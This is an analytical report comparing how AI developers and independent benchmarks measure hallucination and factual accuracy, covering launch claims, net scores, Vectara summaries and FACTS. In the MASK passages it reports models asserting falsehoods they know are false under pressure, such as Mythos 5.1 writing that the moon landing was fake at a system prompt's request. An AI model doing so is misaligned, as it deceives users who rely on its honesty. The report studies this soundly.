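Mythos Preview answered far fewer of the multilingual questions correctly than the English ones, and its net score was lower. It also gave fewer than half as many wrong answers on the multilingual test, because it usually expressed uncertainty instead of answering. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, was 68% on the English questions and 18% on the multilingual ones. Its answers, when it gave them, were about equally reliable on both tests.

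So the same model can look reckless or cautious depending on the questions. A single hallucination rate is therefore a weak guide to how a model will behave on a new subject, even when everyone agrees on the formula. (These figures are secondhand, and the page is not always careful with them. It describes 60.1% as nearly double the 41% that Claude Opus 4.6 got on 100Q-Hard, when it is about one and a half times as much.)

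### False premises and missing files

Closed-book questions have answers, but users often ask about things that don't exist. A model that accepts the false premise can do as much harm as one that gets a date wrong. Anthropic tested this with made-up concepts, fictional theories and non-existent research. It asked about each one twice, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then with a question that presupposes that X exists ("How is X typically applied?"). If a model rejected X in the first answer but accepted it in the second, Anthropic counted the pair as dishonest.

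This definition counts a model as dishonest only if it identifies the theory as fictional one time and goes along with the user the other time. A model that treats the theory as real both times is consistent, so the test doesn't catch it, although the user ends up just as misinformed.

Anthropic found Mythos Preview the most likely of its models to push back. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives it an "honesty rate" of 80.0%, but the caption on Anthropic's chart refers to a dishonesty rate. "Honesty rate" fits Anthropic's description much better, and would mean that the model failed about one time in five.

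Anthropic changed two of the tests between the Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cards. It made the false-premise test much harder because models were doing too well on the old version, and it warns that the results are "not directly comparable to prior figures". On ECLeKTic, it gave Opus 4.6 only questions in their original language, but for the Mythos Preview card it used the translations as well. Both later tests were harder, so a reader who compared the two cards would underestimate the progress. Comparisons within the Mythos Preview card are sound because Anthropic also ran the older models on the new versions.

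Anthropic tested input hallucination with 500 prompts that ask for a tool the model doesn't have and 500 that leave out something essential, such as an attachment. Mythos Preview hallucinated least on both sets. But Anthropic had filtered for prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, and it says this inflates Opus 4.6's rate.

Testing models on prompts that one of them has already failed can heavily bias the comparison against that model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On the prompts the first model failed, its failure rate is 100% and the second model's is 10%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's user-flagged prompts have a milder form of this bias whenever the older model in the comparison produced the flagged answers. Anthropic's warning is specific enough that readers can discount the Opus 4.6 bar and look at the other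 models instead.

By September, the section on honesty and hallucinations in the Mythos 5.1 card no longer included the false-premise and multilingual tests. Of the two earlier cards, the first had an easy false-premise test and the second had a harder one.

### "Hallucinates less"

The Mythos 5.1 card contains three results that a journalist might file under honesty, and they point in different directions.

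- In Anthropic's automated audit, other AI models put each Claude model through about 4,100 simulated investigations. Mythos 5.1 came out as "somewhat more honest" than earlier models and made up the contents of files and messages significantly less often.
- On AA-Omniscience it gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5.
- On MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asked for it, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was fake. Its reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false and considered it low-harm.

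Anthropic deserves credit for putting all three in its executive summary. A less scrupulous company could have cited the audit and truthfully announced only that its new model hallucinates less.

Other Anthropic summaries are vaguer. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. In July, it reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. That admission is useful because a wrong answer is most dangerous when it sounds certain, and a count of wrong answers alone doesn't measure how certain they sounded.

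Factuality has become less prominent in Anthropic's marketing, as it has in OpenAI's. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) has sections on coding, cybersecurity, science, and safety and alignment, but none on factual accuracy.

### Google: percentages correct, with rivals in the table

Google did something at the launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic avoid in their factuality tests. It printed other companies' scores next to its own:

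| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| FACTS Benchmark Suite | 70.5% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 50.8% |

Google wrote both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. SimpleQA Verified is a closed-book test with public questions, cleaned up from OpenAI's SimpleQA. FACTS combines closed-book questions with tasks that involve documents, images and web search. At launch, Google described the FACTS tests as internal and held out, so outsiders had to take the second row on trust.

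Google scored highest on SimpleQA Verified, a test it created, which invites suspicion that the test was rigged. Anthropic's use of SimpleQA Verified and another Google test, ECLeKTic, to evaluate Mythos Preview is some evidence against this, because a competitor would have little reason to adopt tests it thought Google had rigged.

The more serious limitation is that a percentage correct does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 27.9% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 70.7%. If Gemini guessed on every question it missed and Claude declined to answer nearly all of those it missed, Claude would have given fewer wrong answers. The table shows that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than the other three models, but not that it hallucinated less. Readers could easily take "factual accuracy" in a launch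 post to mean both.

SimpleQA Verified is also one of the few tests on which two developers have reported their own scores. Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Mythos Preview apparently got 70.2% five months later. The test has 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points. The 1.9-point gap is therefore too small to show which model was more accurate, even before allowing for the two companies' different set-ups.

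### xAI: a claim-level rate on real queries

In the same month, xAI launched Grok 4.1 with a claim much closer to OpenAI's. It reported that the hallucination rate on a sample of real information-seeking queries from its users fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1. It also reported that the error rate on FActScore, the public set of biography questions that OpenAI had used for GPT-5, fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. Both models ran with web search but without extended reasoning.

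These are relative reductions of 65% and 70%. Because xAI published both rates, readers can also calculate the absolute reduction on real queries, which was about 8 percentage points. The rate appears to be per claim, so roughly one claim in 24 was still wrong. If a typical answer contained ten claims with independent errors, the share of answers with at least one error would have fallen from about 72% to about 35%.

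Grok 4.1's 4.22% is not directly comparable with the 4.5% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT-style prompts. The companies drew on different users, and xAI kept only information-seeking queries. Each company also used its own grader, and graders make enough errors that a difference between them could exceed the 0.3-point gap.

Errors fell by about two thirds on both the private test and FActScore, which use different questions. Outsiders could try to repeat only the FActScore result, but because the two agree, the private result is more believable.

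xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 covers a different kind of honesty. On MASK, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 49% with reasoning and 46% without, up from 43% for Grok 4. As with Mythos 5.1, a model that makes fewer mistakes by accident may still be more willing to say false things on request, and only the good news was in the launch post.

### DeepSeek: a fall in one kind of error

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its reasoning model R1 in May 2025, it announced that hallucination had fallen by about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting, summarising and reading comprehension. These tasks test faithfulness to a supplied text. DeepSeek gave no starting rate and did not describe the prompts or the grader.

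DeepSeek also reported that the new R1's share of correct answers on OpenAI's closed-book SimpleQA test fell from 30.1% to 27.8%. A headline of "half as many hallucinations" would therefore mislead anyone who planned to have the model answer questions without looking anything up.

### The reporting practices side by side

The table describes one launch or card for each developer. OpenAI's row is for the 52.5% claim.

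| Developer and model | Quantity reported | Prompts | Web search | Grader named | Rivals included | Uncertainty given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Relative reduction in wrong claims | Private | Not stated | No | No | Not in the text |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Correct minus incorrect answers | Public | Off | No | No | Yes, error bars |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Percentage correct | Public for SimpleQA Verified, private for FACTS | Off for SimpleQA Verified, mixed for FACTS | Not in the results table | Yes | No |
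| xAI, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Error rates before and after | Private, plus public FActScore | On | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 update (May 2025) | Relative reduction | Not described | Not stated | No | No | Only a rough range |

Google's table is the most useful for choosing between companies, if the reader needs a model that knows a lot, because it is the only one that includes competitors. xAI's figures are a better guide to how far to trust an answer with search switched on, though they cover only xAI's own users and models. Anthropic's test is the easiest to rerun, but it is little help in judging a chatbot that can look things up. DeepSeek's claim, like OpenAI's 52.5%, is evidence only that a new model beat an old one on prompts that nobody else has seen.

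Error bars matter most when differences are small. Without them, a reader of the Mythos 5.1 card might have taken its slightly lower net score for a real decline. They would matter less for xAI's result, because even with only 500 independent claims per model, a fall from 12.09% to 4.22% would be more than four times its standard error. A larger sample would not resolve the doubts about that figure, which concern which queries xAI sampled and how it graded them.

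## Outside tests of what models know without looking anything up

A tester can settle some of what launch announcements leave open by asking every developer's models the same questions and grading all the answers the same way. Closed-book tests are the simplest to run this way because each question has one short answer and no search tool complicates the comparison. The 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 comes from one such test, AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. SimpleQA is an older test from OpenAI itself, and Google has since published a cleaned-up version.

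### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues built the first version in 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages. The facts come from recent, authoritative publications such as official software documentation. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

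An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was too ambiguous, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one web page and has little to do with Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so error rates on this test should be far higher than on everyday questions.

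The test itself has three steps:

1. The model receives a question with no documents or tools. Its instructions are to give just the answer, and to be clear about it if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, since that is better than a wrong answer.
2. A grader model compares the reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.
3. Artificial Analysis calculates accuracy, the net score and the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions not answered correctly.

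The grading is stricter about some details than others. It allows misspelled names, but a model that gives a software version as "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0" is marked incorrect, just as if it had made up a number.

Subtracting wrong answers discourages guessing. OpenAI's own *Why language models hallucinate* explains that a test that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. On such a test, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and loses nothing if it is wrong. Under the net score, the same guess loses 363/365 of a point on average, and a model gains from guessing only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

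In the first results, from November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate in those results, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%, or about 22% of all the questions, so it was wrong more often than it was right. Excluding partially correct answers, about 58% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate was low because it often declined to answer, which made the rate a very poor guide to how far to trust the answers it did give.

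Artificial Analysis replaced this version in October 2026. The new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. It had already switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as grader in August. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so a drop between the two versions does not mean that a model got worse.

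### GPT-5.5: 57% right and 86% "hallucinated"

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and Artificial Analysis tested it on version 1 of its benchmark. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

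GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37% of all the questions, which is bad but far below 86%.

We can work out the same for the other two models from their net scores. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives these as 26 for Opus 4.7 and 33 for Gemini. If *h* is the hallucination rate and *n* is the net score, both written as fractions, then accuracy is (n + h) / (1 + h). The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

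| Model | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 20 | 57% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 26 | about 46% | about 20% | about 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 33 | about 55% | about 22% | about 29% |

GPT-5.5 was worst on every measure of error, but how much worse depends on the denominator. Its hallucination rate was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.7, and it gave wrong answers to 1.9 times as many questions. When it did answer, it was only 1.3 times as likely as Opus 4.7 to be wrong, because Opus also got many of the questions it answered wrong.

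The comparison with Gemini counts more against GPT-5.5, because Gemini answered almost as many questions correctly (about 55% against 57%) and gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. So GPT-5.5's slightly higher share of correct answers doesn't fully explain its errors.

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4, as OpenAI said it had. The Decoder reports a gain of 14 points, mostly from better recall, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. If those are points of net score, GPT-5.4 scored about 6. Its hallucination rate must then have been between 86% and 100%, so it answered between 43% and 47% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrongly, a relative reduction of roughly 15–21%. OpenAI's system card reported a 23% improvement in claim accuracy on user-flagged prompts, which probably means 23% fewer wrong claims. The two tests have so little in common that these figures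 are close partly by luck, but both indicate that GPT-5.5 was moderately better than GPT-5.4.

Another outside test also found GPT-5.5 answering when it should have objected. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai found that GPT-5.5 pushed back about 45% of the time, much the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power for reasoning, pushed back only about 35% of the time. Gostev's explanation is that reasoning models often use the extra thinking to rationalise the nonsense. With 100 questions, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro could be partly chance, but the results show no sign that more reasoning solves the problem.

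### What an OpenAI employee said about the 86%

On launch day, a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News posted the 86% next to Opus's 36%. An OpenAI employee replied with six points, calling them "a few biased defenses". The reply was a forum comment, not a company statement, but it is unusually direct. The six defences vary a lot in quality.

The employee first pointed out that the test switches off web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. That is correct, so the 86% is not an error rate for ChatGPT with search. But the lack of search doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 answered. Every model was instructed to be clear about it if it needed "more context or tools". A model that relies on search for obscure facts could have asked for it, and the grader would have marked the question as not attempted, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave a wrong answer instead.

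The next complaint was that the test gives no credit for hedging, as in "I think it's X, but to be honest I'm not sure." This is mostly fair. The grader has no category for a tentative answer, and the instruction to give only the answer discourages hedging. An outright admission of ignorance counts as not attempted, even when a guess follows. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it is not aware who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply is to be marked as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. A softer hedge around a wrong name would probably count as an error. SimpleQA, OpenAI's own test, treats hedged wrong answers just as harshly, so this is a general weakness of short-answer grading, not unfair treatment of OpenAI by Artificial Analysis.

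GPT-5.5 did have the highest accuracy, as the employee also pointed out, and that should matter to anyone choosing a model for what it knows. But high accuracy doesn't address a complaint about wrong answers, especially when Gemini was nearly as accurate and gave far fewer of them.

A fourth defence was that with any rate over 1%, "whether 30% or 70%", people should check anything important. That is good advice, but the rate still matters because people don't check everything, and the number of errors that go unnoticed depends on how many there were to begin with. If differences between rates above 1% didn't matter, hardly any of OpenAI's announced reductions would matter either, including the 52.5% reduction it announced for GPT-5.5 Instant two weeks later.

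The employee then cited OpenAI's internal results, writing that on ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations, the models had been improving substantially from GPT-5.2 to 5.4 to 5.5, so "progress depends on how you measure it". This is consistent with the outside test, which also found an improvement over GPT-5.4. OpenAI was comparing GPT-5.5 with its own older models, while the critics were comparing it with Claude.

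The last and most technical defence was that a model that asks clarifying questions does better on this test, even if it would be just as likely to hallucinate after getting the clarification. The scoring does work this way, because a request for more context counts as not attempted. A large effect seems unlikely, though, because the question-writing agent was supposed to remove ambiguous questions, which should leave few good reasons to ask for clarification. Measuring the effect would require a breakdown of Claude's abstentions, and Jackson and colleagues don't separate requests for clarification from plain admissions of ignorance.

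The employee ended by saying that Anthropic had done a great job and that OpenAI hoped to catch up on this test. That is the right conclusion, because although the defences about search and hedging limit what the 86% means for users, they do little to explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse than other models tested under the same rules.

### The board in late 2026

At the start of November 2026, before GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A year earlier, the best score was 4.8 on a version where most models scored higher, so the large gain reflects real progress.

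Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the board, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate. Their net scores were almost the same. The last four rows of this table follow from the first two:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (max reasoning) | Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Hallucination rate | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22.1% | 2.2% |
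| Abstained or partially correct | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Wrong, out of right and wrong answers | 24% | 4% |

With 3,000 questions, a difference of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful, so the models are effectively tied on net score. But Fable answered 20 more questions in every 100 correctly than Argon, and gave about ten times as many wrong answers. Argon left about half the questions without a full answer. Fable is better for a lawyer who wants a quick pointer and will look up the case anyway, while Argon is better for a company that plans to put the answers into a database unchecked.

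The tie depends on letting one wrong answer cancel one right answer. Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a future version could subtract only half a point for an error, which would put Fable ahead by about 57 to 47. Subtracting three points, which might suit medicine better, would put Argon ahead by about 42 to 2. No single penalty is right for everyone, and readers can easily apply their own if they have the accuracy and the share of wrong answers.

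But Carbon's first place doesn't depend much on such choices. Its hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Artificial Analysis also includes this test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the absence of hallucination for 5%. On that formula Argon earns about 9.6 index points from the test and Fable about 8.3, although the firm's net score puts the two models level.

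The board is also useful for checking developers' announcements, as long as both scores come from the same questions. Anthropic reported a net score equivalent to 57 for Mythos 5.1 in September, while Fable 5.1, a configuration of the same model, scores 46 on the board. The difference probably comes mainly from the questions rather than from Anthropic inflating its score. Anthropic's system card appeared a month before version 1.1, so Anthropic must have used the older public questions, and Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on the new ones. Fable's safeguards, which can pass some questions to an older model, may account for a little more of the gap.

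For OpenAI's models, the board's autumn results again match the developer's account of the direction of change. GPT-6 Astra hallucinates less on the board than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had reported "substantially fewer" factual errors for Astra. This agreement makes the claimed improvement more credible, because the board tests expert knowledge closed-book while OpenAI used a private set of user-flagged conversations, and the two tests are unlikely to share the same faults. It can't confirm the size of the improvement, because OpenAI gave no percentage in its text.

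### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024, with 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. People wrote the questions, unlike those in AA-Omniscience. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only those where both people's answers agreed. Most questions also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate at least once. At release, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly.

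Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, in September 2025. They removed near-duplicates and questions with unreliable reference answers, and evened out the mix of topics. Scores on the two versions are therefore not interchangeable, and announcements sometimes make it hard to tell which one a developer used.

Both tests can report an F-score as well as accuracy. The F-score is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the fraction of all questions answered correctly and the fraction of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to 2*c* / (all questions + attempted questions), where *c* is the number of correct answers. The model from the first section with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions would get 120 / 180, or 67%.

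The F-score discourages guessing less than the net score does. One more guess, with a probability *p* of being right, adds 2*p* on average to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator. That raises the score whenever *p* is more than half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 70%, any guess with more than a 35% chance of being right raises the score on average. The chance has to exceed 50% to raise the net score, and only has to exceed zero to raise plain accuracy. Three models, each trained to do well on a different one of these measures, would guess to different degrees even if they had learned the same facts.

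Readers mostly depend on developers for SimpleQA Verified scores, such as the 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and the 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Google hosts a public leaderboard for the test on Kaggle, its data-science site. Artificial Analysis runs dozens of benchmarks, but its list includes neither SimpleQA nor SimpleQA Verified.

SimpleQA Verified is only partly an outside test. When Anthropic uses Google's questions, it can't choose how hard they are, but it does choose the test settings and whether to publish the score. Publishing the questions and answers lets anyone repeat the test, but it also makes them likely to leak into training data. A score from SimpleQA Verified is better evidence than one from a private test that nobody else can run, but weaker evidence than one from Artificial Analysis, which does not publish most of its questions.

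### What changes when the model can search

These tests can't show how often a product with web search misleads people, and gains in one setting may not carry over to the other. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking's advantage over its predecessor was about 31% with search and under 6% without it.

Closed-book results are still relevant to such products, partly because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP" in which the letters clearly stand for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get nothing useful.

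The other reason is that many products let the model decide when to search, and nothing obvious would prompt a search when the model fails to detect a gap in its knowledge. Suppose a product searches only when its model would otherwise have abstained or given a partial answer, and every search finds the right answer. For every 100 of the April questions, GPT-5.5 would search about 6 times, and its 37 wrong answers would remain, leaving it with 63 right. Opus 4.7 would search about 35 times and end up with about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, even though GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly without searching.

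The real gap is probably much smaller. OpenAI trains its models to use search, and a model can learn to look up every drug dose or court ruling, whether or not it is uncertain. If GPT-5.5 does that in ChatGPT, users would never see many of those 37 wrong answers.

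## Outside tests with source documents or web search

People often give a chatbot a document, such as a contract to summarise, or leave web search on. Outside testers cover the first situation by giving the model a document and requiring it to use only the information there. For the second, they let the model search the web and require it to cite sources for what it writes. This second design can also test the OpenAI employee's defence that closed-book error rates matter less because ChatGPT searches the web.

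### How Vectara scores summaries

Vectara sells software that lets companies build AI systems on top of their own documents. Since 2023 it has also run a widely cited hallucination leaderboard, which works like this:

1. The model gets an article and writes a summary of it. The current instructions tell it to use only the information in the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length.
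2. HHEM, a classifier that Vectara built to detect hallucinations, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated summaries divided by the number of summaries the model wrote.

Vectara's hallucination rate is measured per summary, so a long summary has more chances to fail than a short one. The rate excludes refusals, so a model can lower it by skipping hard articles. If a model would hallucinate on 15 articles out of 100 but refuses five of those, its rate falls from 15% to 10.5% (10 out of 95). Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and left models below 95% out of its chart of the best performers.

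The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By 2025 the top models' scores were close together, and in late 2025 Vectara switched to a new set of over 7,700 articles. The new articles run up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex. One example, from a technical manual, explains which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

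On Vectara's leaderboard, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on the old test set and 15.1% on the new one. A developer could truthfully cite the lower rate as the model's score while a critic cited the higher one. The difference came from the test, since Vectara found higher rates on longer and more complex articles and had also reworded the instructions.

Longer summaries alone probably don't explain the increase. If every statement had the same chance of being unsupported, and errors were independent, the new summaries would need nearly 12 times as many statements as the old ones for the rate to rise from 1.4% to 15.1%. Unless the summaries grew that much, the harder text must also have contributed.

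The new set separates models better. On the old set of 1,000 articles, a rate of 1.4% means 14 bad summaries, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 0.7 points. A model at 0.9% might therefore be no better than one at 1.9%. On the new set, GPT-5's rate is 15.1%, with a margin of about 0.8 points.

Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. The articles are private, and the leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM, not the open one, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*. Vectara sells that detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and recommended both at the end of its post about the new leaderboard. It therefore has a motive to make hallucination look common, but no obvious motive to favour either OpenAI or Google.

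### Why reasoning models often score worse

The most advanced models did poorly in the first results on the new set. Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, and more than 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. Google's much lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

Vectara had seen something similar on its older set, where DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for the general-purpose DeepSeek V3. Xu and Mendelevitch concluded in Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* that reasoning was probably not the main cause, and that R1 was "overhelping" by adding facts that were correct but absent from the source. For example, R1's summary of an article about *Weekly Idol* called it a South Korean television show. This was true, but the article hadn't said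 the show was South Korean, so the addition counted as a hallucination.

The 0.5 cutoff may exaggerate the difference. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports that the two models' median HHEM scores were nearly the same, but R1's scores were far more spread out. Vectara hypothesizes that R1 wrote many more borderline summaries. If so, many of them could have fallen just below the cutoff, which would give R1 a much higher hallucination rate even though its typical summary was about as faithful as V3's.

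In May 2025, DeepSeek announced that an update to R1 had cut hallucination by 45–50% in tasks like summarising. If that reduction had carried over to Vectara's old set, R1's rate would have dropped from 14.3% to between 7% and 8%, a real improvement but still about twice V3's rate.

Other comparisons don't show that reasoning generally makes models less faithful. When Vectara compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o, HHEM flagged 2.4% of o1's summaries as unfaithful and 1.5% of GPT-4o's. Vectara then used a grading method from Google's FACTS project, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and the order reversed, to 1.0% for o1 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. If Vectara used its 1,000 articles, the gaps are nine and five summaries, which is too few to show which model is more faithful.

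Results from tests with different tasks are mixed, but mostly favour reasoning. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against small artificial worlds whose true state is known. On its hardest grid-world tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had error rates about two percentage points lower in what appears to be their thinking mode than without it. On legal questions in HalluHard, a test with web search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and 28.8% at low effort. The rate rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. For Claude Opus 4.5, more effort made almost no difference.

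The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model recall and check facts, but also gives it more material to add. The instructions in Vectara's test forbid adding material.

### Should a correct addition count as an error?

On Vectara's task, a detail that isn't in the source should count as an error even if it's true. A lawyer reading a summary of a witness statement needs to know that everything in it came from the witness, and a plausible addition is harder to spot than an absurd one. A model that correctly adds "South Korean" to one summary will sometimes add the wrong country to another.

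But a correct addition isn't a factual error, and most readers of a television listing would welcome it. FaithBench, a set of summaries with hallucinations labelled by people, classes such additions as "benign" rather than "unwanted". Vectara's rate combines the two, so a model that invents a drug dose in one summary in ten could have the same score as one that adds a correct nationality as often.

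*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) raises a further problem with this type of test. It partly measures whether a model follows the instruction to stay within a document, so a bad score may reflect a failure to follow that instruction more than a tendency to make things up. This explanation fits R1's behaviour well.

GPT-5's 15.1% measures faithfulness, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 makes fewer factual errors than its predecessors. Vectara's figures would be much more useful for checking launch claims if they separated benign hallucinations from unwanted ones. Vectara has built a second leaderboard around FaithJudge, a language-model grader that works from examples annotated by people. This leaderboard covers summaries, question answering and writing from data, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

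### The FACTS suite

Google DeepMind built FACTS with other parts of Google, including Kaggle, which runs all the models. As Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the overall score is the plain average of four tests:

- **Grounding.** The model gets a document and a request that needs a long answer. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it and it properly addresses the request.
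- **Search.** The model answers 1,884 questions with a search tool, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave.
- **Memory**, which Google calls "Parametric". The model answers 2,104 closed-book questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*.
- **Images**, or "Multimodal". The model answers about 1,500 questions about pictures. It has to cover the essential facts and contradict nothing.

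FACTS marks an answer as inaccurate if it doesn't address the request, even if it is faithful to the source document. This keeps a model from getting credit for a vague answer, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell.

These are some of the scores from December 2025, as percentages of answers that passed:

| Model | Average | Grounding | Search | Memory | Images |
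|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.1 | 61.8 | 74.5 | 29.0 | 31.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall because of its scores on memory and search. It scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on images and about five points lower on grounding, a gap too large for the margins of error to easily explain. On this evidence, someone who mainly wanted a model to summarise documents had no reason to upgrade, even though the newer model was "more factual" overall.

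Google published averages for four of these models when it launched Gemini 3 Pro a month earlier. The averages in the table are 1.3 to 1.7 points lower for all four, but the order is the same, so the launch table holds up reasonably well, at least against Google's own later measurement.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* took the top score of 68.8% to mean that the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time. This is a misreading, because the other 31.2% includes abstentions, incomplete answers about pictures, and long answers with one unsupported claim among many correct ones.

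On the search test, Gemini 3 Pro ranks above Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy but gave slightly more false answers, because it declined fewer questions. Gemini answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and declined 4.4%, so it was wrong on about 12%. Claude answered 73.2% correctly and declined 16.9%, so it was wrong on about 10%.

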